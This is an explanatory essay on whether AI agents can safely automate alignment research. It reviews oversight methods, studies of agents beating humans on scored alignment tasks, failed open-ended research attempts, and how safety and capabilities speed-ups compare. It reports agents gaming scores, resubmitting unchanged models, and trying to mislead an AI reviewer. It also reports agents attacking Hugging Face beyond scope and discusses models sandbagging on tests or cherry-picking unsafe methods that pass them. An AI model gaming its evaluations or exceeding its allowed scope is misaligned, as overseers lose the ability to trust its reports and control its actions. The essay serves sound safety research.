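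Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to study tasks where somebody knows the right answer. In one design, non-experts supervise an AI on problems that are hard for them but easy for an expert, who then checks the results. In another, agents work on research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project, then compare its work with what the human team did next. Both designs could show how quickly an agent's reliability falls as supervision gets harder, but neither reproduces a problem that no human can judge.

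### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means helping people judge work they can't check unaided. The help can be as simple as better training for reviewers, or software that makes an agent point out its most important decisions. Groups of experts can also judge better if they follow a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which they give their opinions separately, see a summary of what the others think, and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect that such improvements won't be enough, because human judgement has limits however well people organise it.

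More ambitious methods divide a hard question into easier ones. In one well-known proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about whether a claim is true and a human judges the result. If the claim rests on a proof with a thousand steps, the AI that disputes it has to point to one faulty step, and the human checks only that step.

A safety assessment is harder to divide up in this way. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned toy model reveals about whether the real model is scheming, and experts could disagree about that just as they disagree about the whole assessment. Dividing the work still helps if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of the questions that matter for alignment.

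Combining the answers is a further problem. Take the ten tests again, and suppose ten judges each estimate how often a misaligned model would pass one test. Allowing for the possible flaw, the right answer for each test is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Even if all ten judges got this exactly right, a developer who multiplied their answers together would put the risk at about one in 1.6 million, when the true figure is 4.8%. Checking each judge's answer more carefully would not reveal the error, because it is in the multiplication. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method deals with this satisfactorily.

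Carlsmith similarly doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided it into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. Experts might be just as unable to evaluate research far beyond human level. But the first automated researchers would only need to match top human experts, and Carlsmith considers research at that level substantially easier to evaluate.

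### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith's essay came out a year before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, but it contains a reply to much of their argument. He agrees that people could fail to evaluate AI research even when no AI is scheming. An AI might play to its evaluators' biases, cheat on their tests, or produce work they don't know how to judge. He is still fairly optimistic about empirical research.

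Scientists routinely make fuzzy judgements, such as whether an experiment was well designed or an explanation fits the data. They still have a good record, which Carlsmith attributes to frequently checking their ideas against experimental results and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either progress more slowly. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Much of alignment research involves plenty of experiments, so he expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. The conceptual part is more like philosophy, where many questions remain unsettled after centuries of argument.

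In Carlsmith's plan, agents would help with the conceptual part by testing many versions of debate and other forms of oversight, and by studying how well AI generalises from easy tasks to hard ones. They could also improve the tools for looking inside models.

Those tools matter because evaluators rarely judge work entirely on its own merits. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because this suspect couldn't have invented such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. We also trust a colleague's research partly because we have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and with AI we often lack that reason. If researchers could see from a model's internal workings that it was trying its hardest to do good research, they could rely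 more on its work even where they couldn't check it.

He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI to design products, plan strategies and find treatments for cancer, and success at these is also hard to judge, at least in the short run. They therefore have good reason to invest in better evaluation, and alignment researchers could borrow the methods. But the methods might come too late, particularly if companies concentrate on automating AI research before they turn to biology. Bad evaluations are also more dangerous in alignment. When capabilities researchers misjudge something, a training run fails and they try again, whereas a flaw in a safety assessment might be catastrophic.

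In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that normal science also relies heavily on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different numbers, so somebody has to work out why they disagree and which to believe. Carlsmith accepts that scientists must interpret their results, but he points out that an interpretation often leads to further predictions they can test. A scientist who doubts a measurement of brain chemistry can measure again in another way, but directly testing what a model would do if it had real power over people is too dangerous.

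Carlsmith's reply therefore answers the sweeping worry that nobody could trust any alignment research by AI. It is less effective against doubts about the final assessment. He acknowledges that a safety case for an automated researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, and the ten tests went wrong at that step.

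Researchers still disagree about how much conceptual work has to come before the first trustworthy automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one requires no major conceptual advances beyond those that experiments can test. He suggests that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research that they could check by experiment or mathematics. But rocket engineers could also learn from early designs that exploded, and alignment researchers need to avoid learning from comparable failures.

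### Who checks a method that an AI invented?

The 2024 post *Automation collapse* distinguishes four degrees of automation by what is left for humans to check.

| What AI does | What humans check |
|---|---|
| Fills in the details of a safety method that humans designed | That the details can't make the method unsafe |
| Invents the safety method | How the resulting AI systems perform in tests |
| Invents the safety method and new experiments | The method, the experiments and the reasoning behind them, as well as the results |
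| Does the research and decides whether it is right | Nothing |

Humans could judge an AI's new alignment methods by testing the systems they produce, without understanding the methods themselves, but they would need good reason to believe that the tests would catch a badly behaved system. Suppose one unsafe method in a thousand passes the tests by luck. An agent that tried 5,000 unsafe methods would find about five that passed, and might present one of them as a success.

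The humans therefore have to explain why the whole arrangement is safe, including the research agent, what it is allowed to do, and the tests. Once they have a convincing explanation, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left the details to AI, which is the "collapse" of the title. Automation could still make research much faster, but the post recommends writing down the safety argument before launching such a programme, and asking whether a simpler arrangement with less automation would do. That might work with weaker models, which are available sooner and easier to keep secure.

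Humans can avoid the collapse by reading and judging the AI's reasoning as well as its results. But they would then face the kinds of argument that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge, and they could be misled in either direction. For example, an agent looking for misalignment might reword a harmless request thousands of times until a mostly aligned model did something bad. The bad behaviour would be real, but it might never occur in practice and would be poor evidence that the model meant any harm. A reviewer would have to understand in detail how the agent had found the request to realise this.

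A commenter on the post made the more general point that whether people study how a system works or watch what it does, they need an argument for why their observations imply that it's safe. Carlsmith's plan needs such an argument too. Automated experiments can supply an enormous amount of data about oversight methods, but people still have to argue that a method that worked in the experiments will work on the next AI system.

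Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis and is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, still thinks the leading companies' plans could succeed. But he is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will, according to the summary of a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*.

### Is alignment solvable at all?

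Better checks on alignment research wouldn't help much if alignment were impossible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, comes closer than the others to saying that it is, although the title is stronger than the argument. Großmann accepts that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, but argues that they can't guarantee a complex system will behave as intended in every situation.

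Part of the case is mathematical. Deciding whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property on all possible inputs is "NP-hard", which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. For systems general enough to run any program, no method can always give a correct answer, however long it takes. A finite number of tests can't settle the question either, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

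These results concern the worst case. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, yet engineers have proved that particular programs work correctly. An overall safety assessment is also an estimate of probability, so it doesn't require certainty about every possible input. The results rule out a universal procedure for certifying AI systems, whether humans or agents do the research, but they don't show that an assessment of one system must be unreliable.

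Großmann replies that a "good enough" system may still fail too often when used at scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. That would be a nuisance if the failures were rude answers, but intolerable if they were attacks on power stations.

Another objection is that alignment has no clear target, because people's values conflict and change. Defining alignment by what developers and users intend avoids some of this, since developers can tell whether a model did what they wanted without settling what is good for humanity. But intentions can be vague too, and after an accident it's easy to call almost any bad result unintended. Großmann therefore wants people to specify the target in advance. Otherwise an automated researcher could report that the next system was 99% likely to be aligned, and nobody could say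 exactly what the number meant.

Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, and this is the objection that matters most for automated research. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but came up with less ethical solutions. The models had been trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. In the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

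Großmann admits that none of the experiments on groups established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. Even so, an automated research programme would consist of many agents working together, so a good assessment of one copy might not apply to ten thousand of them. The developer would have to test the agents in the kinds of groups they would work in, and retest them whenever those groups changed.

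## Do the successes so far reach the problems that matter?

In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents alignment problems with numerical scores, and the agents beat human researchers on both. But when a Princeton-led team gave agents open-ended questions without a score, experts rejected both resulting papers. How far money can buy alignment research depends on whether most of the work resembles the scored problems or the open-ended questions.

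### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on the often incorrect labels that a smaller, weaker model produces. The strong model may copy the weak model's mistakes, but it may also end up much better than the weak model if the labels bring out knowledge it already had.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods that bring about the second result. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and has to pick the one that people preferred. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

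PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the right reply 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 would then mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid people in its later study, their time cost about $17,000. The agents therefore made much more progress for a similar cost. But the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to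 invent new ones, and the $18,000 leaves out the human work of building the agents' test environment.

Wen and colleagues could still understand what the agents had invented. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of which examples are alike. The researchers found this idea "alien", but they spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. That supports Leike's claim that good ideas are easier to recognise than to have, at least when there is a score to help.

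### How well the methods transferred

The agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see their score each time, so they could exploit the test. For example, an agent would change only one answer and check whether the score went up. If it did, the new answer was right. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

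The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

For this reason, tests on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

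The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out what the model knew was too crude. One trial of one method can't show that the approach fails on large models, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them.

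Another difficulty is that the agents improved their methods using scores based on correct labels. In the situation the experiment imitates, people don't know the correct labels, so a developer would have to rely on a method found on easier problems. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method would let developers train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning research projects. A method whose score halves between maths and coding isn't general enough to rely on for this.

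### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers problems closer to a developer's everyday work. It examines ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small, openly available model.

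Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful AI chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, trying roughly 150 methods per failure.

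On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents needed a method that improved on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

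Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers also used a benchmark the agents never saw, to check that the agents hadn't merely learned to pass particular tests. The leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the conversations staged by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool.

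Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not including the chips. The scalability argument looks right for problems like these. Someone could buy fixes for twenty more failures, as long as good benchmarks for those failures existed.

However, all ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but they used so few test questions that the check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic nevertheless stated in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities.

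The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. An attempt is a single session in which an agent proposes and tests one method, not a full 48-hour run. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plan. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none was among the methods they reported. But the monitor checking for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, which may share the agents' blind spots, so 2.4% is a minimum.

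In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the safety of a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This is the closest these studies came to the bootstrapping plan. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

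That is an impressive result, but Petri was the score the agent was trying to raise, so it was no longer an independent test. The score also covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic has to align its released models in many other ways. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

### A hundred and fifty tries against one

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience, had published on one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

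Anthropic illustrated this with deception, where the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers averaged 20%. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one of the six people closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The human researchers also never saw a score. They submitted an idea, the team implemented it, and they had no chance to revise it. An agent whose method failed could find out why and fix it in the next session, or borrow code from an agent that was doing better. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of the ideas for those three might have worked well on a second try.

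More tries raise the best score considerably, even without any learning. Suppose humans and agents are equally good, and their methods close 30% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four human ideas will score about 40% on average, and the best of 150 agent methods about 56%. Part of this advantage is real, since someone who tries 150 different methods will usually find a better one than someone who tries four. The rest is luck, because the top-scoring method tends to be one whose benchmark score happened to be too high.

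Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test would give human researchers the same chips, scores and 48 hours, or compare their ideas with only the first method each agent proposed.

The contest was unequal, but it still matters for budgeting. A human researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate, more than the model fees for all 150 of the agents' attempts. If a problem allows that many cheap attempts, it may not matter who has the better first idea. The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and found no clear difference between the two sets. This fits Leike's view that agents can make up for poor research taste by trying many things, but only where a score shows which of them worked.

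### Why the title changed

Chen and colleagues later renamed their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". They had already limited their claim to such failures in the first version's summary, so the new title mostly matched what the text already said. But they also changed some of the text. They now described the benchmarks used to judge the fixes as "pre-specified" instead of "objective", and the human proposals as "one-shot methods". They also added "largely" to several statements that the fixes preserved capability.

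A failure is well characterised once people have noticed it, described it and built a good test for it. This excludes failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark and, above all, scheming, because a scheming system would try to do well on the test. The study covered deception only in the form of a small model under pressure saying something it knew to be false.

The second concession is that people choose the benchmarks and can choose badly. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before accepting it, which would catch obvious mistakes, but subtler ones are common in the field. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a well-known test of social bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. An agent that raised a model's score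 on that test might have improved the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

Using several benchmarks helps only if they differ. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may deliberately underperform when they notice a test. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks with different sources and formats, and found that targeting only one of them did not improve results on other tests.

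One hopeful reply is that researchers can keep building benchmarks until most of alignment is well characterised. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck as agents take over the rest of the work. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, and a model that would use the failures of earlier AI models to predict those of the next generation.

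But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. If each attempt took two days, five agents could make only five attempts in 48 hours, instead of the 150 they make now. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities.

### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that found fixes for all ten failures, did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results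 as they would any conference submission.

One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

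The agents did all the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human researchers' own.

Both agents went wrong after their early experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways to build its detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

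This is partly reassuring, because expert reviewers easily saw that the work was bad, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about bad research that looks good. But an agent that reasons "I found no way to do this, so there isn't one" could do real damage in a safety assessment by reasoning "I found no sign of scheming, so there isn't any".

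Conference standards also differ somewhat from those that safety work needs. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery were versions of one published technique. NeurIPS reviewers might well have rejected them as unoriginal, but the methods did reduce flattery. For alignment, a lack of novelty is therefore less serious than conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, and the reviewers complained of both.

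Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. One grader, David Africa, had argued in March that research taste would remain a bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they have published the reviews so that others can check them. A rerun of the second question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

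*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four other attempts to automate whole papers. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper for a venue that required an AI as first author.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is more favourable. An AI reviewer gave 39 papers by the agent Claude Code an average of 5.45, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at another leading conference. But those two averages are only a quarter of a point apart, so the reviewer's scores are weak evidence of quality. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected.

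### Can AI judge conceptual work?

Conceptual alignment research is harder still to test, because no experiment shows who is right. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) get around this by grading arguments rather than conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on whether a moral theory is true, but they often agree that a particular objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated how strong, correct and clear each critique was, and how central the point it attacked was.

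One text is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique close to zero, because the first premise is only about what she believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical mistake, in which the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

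They have since built a larger dataset, LMCA, which has 1,461 arguments according to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Models are scored on how closely their ratings match the experts'. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other benchmarks to track progress.

A high score would be encouraging, but a model might get one by recognising style. In the 2025 dataset, AI-written critiques were mostly weak, while long ones written by the team were nearly always strong. Judging short arguments is also only part of conceptual research. That task doesn't test, for instance, whether a model could come up with a useful definition of scheming.

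*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task closer to the daily work of alignment researchers, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The benchmark has 92 pairs, limited to cases in which experienced researchers felt strongly about their choice. Human researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing.

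This is compatible with Leike's report that Claude models pass his team's brainstorming interview, since a model could produce plausible proposals and still be bad at choosing between them. In that case, if a grant paid for thousands of AI proposals, people would still have to choose between them.

*TASTE* tests whether a model's judgement matches that of experienced researchers, which doesn't show whether the judgement is right. If those researchers are systematically wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for hard-to-supervise tasks, a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

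### An experiment that could settle the question

To trust a safety assessment that agents helped write, a developer needs to know how often experts accept an AI's wrong conclusions on fuzzy questions, and whether they accept wrong conclusions from humans less often. None of these studies measured that. Both Anthropic teams have released their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments, but doing so would only confirm what agents can do when they have a score.

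A better experiment would give agents and human researchers the same budget, the same number of attempts and the same questions, with answers only the testers know. The testers could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, mix it in with ordinary models, and ask whether each model has a hidden goal. They could also use unpublished research, as Kirgis and colleagues did, if a second team had already confirmed the findings.

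The testers would then plant errors in some of the reports from both groups. One report might draw a sweeping conclusion from six examples, and another might rely on a test whose file name reveals its purpose. Some of the errors should come from real research by AI agents, since people may not think of the mistakes agents make. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found five cases in which an agent's AI assistants had invented or misreported results.

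Finally, experts who had not worked on the questions would review the reports without knowing who wrote them. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often tell when an AI had written a text, so somebody would have to rewrite all the reports in the same style without correcting their reasoning.

The main result would be the share of reports in which the reviewers accepted a wrong conclusion. If the true shares were 5% for human reports and 30% for AI reports, about 35 reports from each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The testers would need about 200 from each to tell 10% from 20%. Model fees for 200 AI reports would be $600,000, at $3,000 a report. The reviewers' time would be harder to find, since 400 reports at two days each would take one expert more than three years.

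| What the experiment finds on fuzzy questions | What it would mean for a funder |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept wrong conclusions from agents no more often than from humans, and agents are right about as often | Money can buy much more than fixes for known failures |
| Agents are often wrong, but reviewers notice | Agents are useful mainly where there is a score, and people must do the rest |
| Agents are often wrong, and reviewers accept their conclusions | More automated research could make safety assessments worse |

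The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues points to the second row, but it involved only two papers, and its reviewers knew the subject unusually well. With less specialised reviewers, the result might have fit the third row.

Like the designs that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, this experiment can't cover questions that nobody can answer. The testers would also have to repeat it with fresh questions for each new generation of models, because the old answers might be in the new models' training data.

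## Does AI labour speed up safety more than it speeds up capabilities?

Even alignment research that everyone trusted would be of little use if it arrived after the system it was meant to make safe. The agents that run alignment experiments can also help build more powerful models, so cheap AI labour speeds up the development of dangerous systems as well as safety research.

### Two feedback loops

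Carlsmith describes the problem by comparing a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI system it has built, with its safety range, the level of capability it knows how to make safe. Roughly speaking, the developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range.

AI labour can speed up both safety and capabilities. In the capability feedback loop, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them improve it further. In the safety feedback loop, better AI helps with the things that keep people safe, such as alignment research, risk estimates, and coordination between companies and governments. Carlsmith is most worried by scenarios in which the capability loop suddenly speeds up. If AI labour went only into capabilities, a small number of human safety researchers would have to keep up with an enormous and very fast AI workforce. The safety loop has to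 run fast enough to keep the safety range ahead of the capability frontier, or else hold the frontier back, for example by producing evidence that persuades governments to order a pause.

Capabilities research directly produces a better AI researcher for the next round. Alignment research makes the next AI safer to use, but not necessarily better at research, so safety gets much of its speed from advances in capabilities and can't easily speed up alone. Alignment research does seem to create some feedback of its own, because a developer can give a more trustworthy agent work that it would have kept from a less trustworthy one. For that reason, some sceptics' conclusion that safety has no real feedback loop, and falls further behind with every advance in capabilities, seems too strong.

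### A timing example

Suppose alignment would take human researchers 20 years, and a dangerous level of capability would take them 5. Without help from AI, alignment would be solved 15 years too late. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes 4 years and the dangerous capability takes 1, so alignment is solved 3 years too late.

An equal speed-up helps only if developers stop or slow down when they reach the dangerous level. If they keep building during the three years, capabilities will advance by as much as they used to in 15, and the frontier will end up just as far beyond the safety range as before. However, a three-year wait is much easier to agree on than a 15-year one.

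In general, let *A* and *C* be the years of work that alignment and the dangerous capability need, let *a* and *c* be the speed-ups from AI, and let *d* be any deliberate delay in years. Safety arrives in time if

*A*/*a* ≤ *C*/*c* + *d*.

With no delay and *c* at 5, alignment research would have to go 20 times as fast as it does with humans alone. If the dangerous system were delayed by two years, it would arrive after three years, and alignment research would need a speed-up of 20/3, or about 6.7. With a three-year delay, the original fivefold speed-up would be enough.

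| Speed-up of alignment | Speed-up of capabilities | Alignment takes | Dangerous capability takes | Safety arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 years | 5 years | 15 years late |
| 5 times | 5 times | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years late |
| 10 times | 2 times | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months early |
| 2 times | 10 times | 10 years | 6 months | 9.5 years late |

The 20 and the 5 are invented, and nobody knows the real numbers. If alignment needed less work than the dangerous capability, equal speed-ups would be fine.

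### Why safety might gain more

Capabilities research needs a huge amount of computing power, which extra AI workers don't provide. One commenter on Michael Dickens's *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* argued that safety research is limited more by labour than by computing power, and that researchers could in principle solve much of it by theory alone. If so, a sudden increase in AI labour should help safety more than capabilities.

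The third row of the table shows how this could happen. Suppose half the time in capabilities research is spent waiting for training runs that AI labour can't shorten, compared with a tenth of the time in alignment research. Even infinitely fast agents could then at most double the pace of capabilities research, but they could make alignment research up to ten times as fast.

It's not clear that safety needs so little computing power, though. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's researchers thought they would need far more computing power to find every feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet than it took to train the model. Dickens replied that Anthropic also says it has to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, the experiments will become more expensive with each generation. People may also remain a bottleneck. If they still did a fifth of the alignment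 work at their old pace, alignment would take at least 4 years and be 18 months late, even if capabilities research only doubled in speed.

The first commenter also suggested that a solution to alignment might last. Capabilities researchers can keep finding better algorithms more or less forever, but a method that kept working on much stronger systems would solve alignment for good, which would be a big advantage for safety. However, the usual bootstrapping plan doesn't depend on such a method, since it requires a new safety assessment for every generation.

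### Why capabilities might gain more

*Takes on automating alignment*, a post from April 2026, also points out that AI agents do best when they have a score to improve. Capabilities researchers have such a score for much of their work. At Anthropic, models are now much better than people at speeding up AI training when both are given the same amount of time. Alignment researchers have scores for known failures, but not for the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

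This advantage has limits. Carlsmith thinks some capabilities research also requires real scientific judgement, especially when experiments take a long time or a team has to decide which ones to run on its scarce chips. If AI has poor research taste, that will hold back both kinds of research.

Timing could hurt safety even if AI eventually sped up safety and capabilities research equally. The two use many of the same skills, so AI will probably become good at both at about the same time. Once it can make alignment research several times as fast, systems far beyond human level may be only years or months away. Nobody knows whether models will become good at alignment research before they become good at dangerous things such as hacking.

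In the timing example, suppose AI help arrives only after four years. By then, people have done 4 of the 20 years of alignment work and 4 of the 5 years of capabilities work. With the fivefold speed-up, the dangerous system is about ten weeks away. To finish the remaining 16 years of alignment work in that time, agents would have to work 80 times as fast as people, compared with 20 times if they had been available from the start. A plan that leaves nearly all alignment work to AI at the last moment needs an enormous speed-up, and each year of alignment work that people do beforehand reduces the speed-up needed.

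### Where companies will put the labour

The speed-ups also depend on how companies use their AI. Dickens points out that companies already employ plenty of human researchers and put most of them on capabilities, and he expects them to do the same with human-level AI. He doubts that they would change their priorities once their models were close to dangerous, though they might say they are only waiting because today's models are far from that point. He thinks the leading company will probably have a competitor only a few months behind and will say that it can't risk stopping. In his view, a company that really intended to put safety first later would show it by doing so now.

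The commenter who thought safety was short of labour questioned whether priorities needed to change. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, that 5% will buy a larger and more capable workforce as AI improves, just as the problem gets harder. In one optimistic scenario, a company's AI does as much work in a year as 3 million top researchers, with each copy working 50 times as fast as a person. If a fifth of this labour went to alignment, two months of it would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 of the best people in the world.

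That is far more research than the field produces now. But the scenario assumes agents that try hard to do the right thing even on work that nobody can check, and developers don't know how to build those yet. A fixed share also doesn't change the balance between the two fields. If AI labour is equally useful to both, they speed up equally, as in the timing example, and the company's frontier moves just as far beyond its safety range. Dickens accepted that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be.

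A second commenter was more pessimistic about the 5%. A company might fund alignment work only when misalignment visibly interferes with its products. Work on dangers that haven't yet harmed the company would then never get a fixed share of the AI labour.

### What developers measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which measures how much of its AI research and development its own models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

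Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The same month, OpenAI made the vaguer claim that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it.

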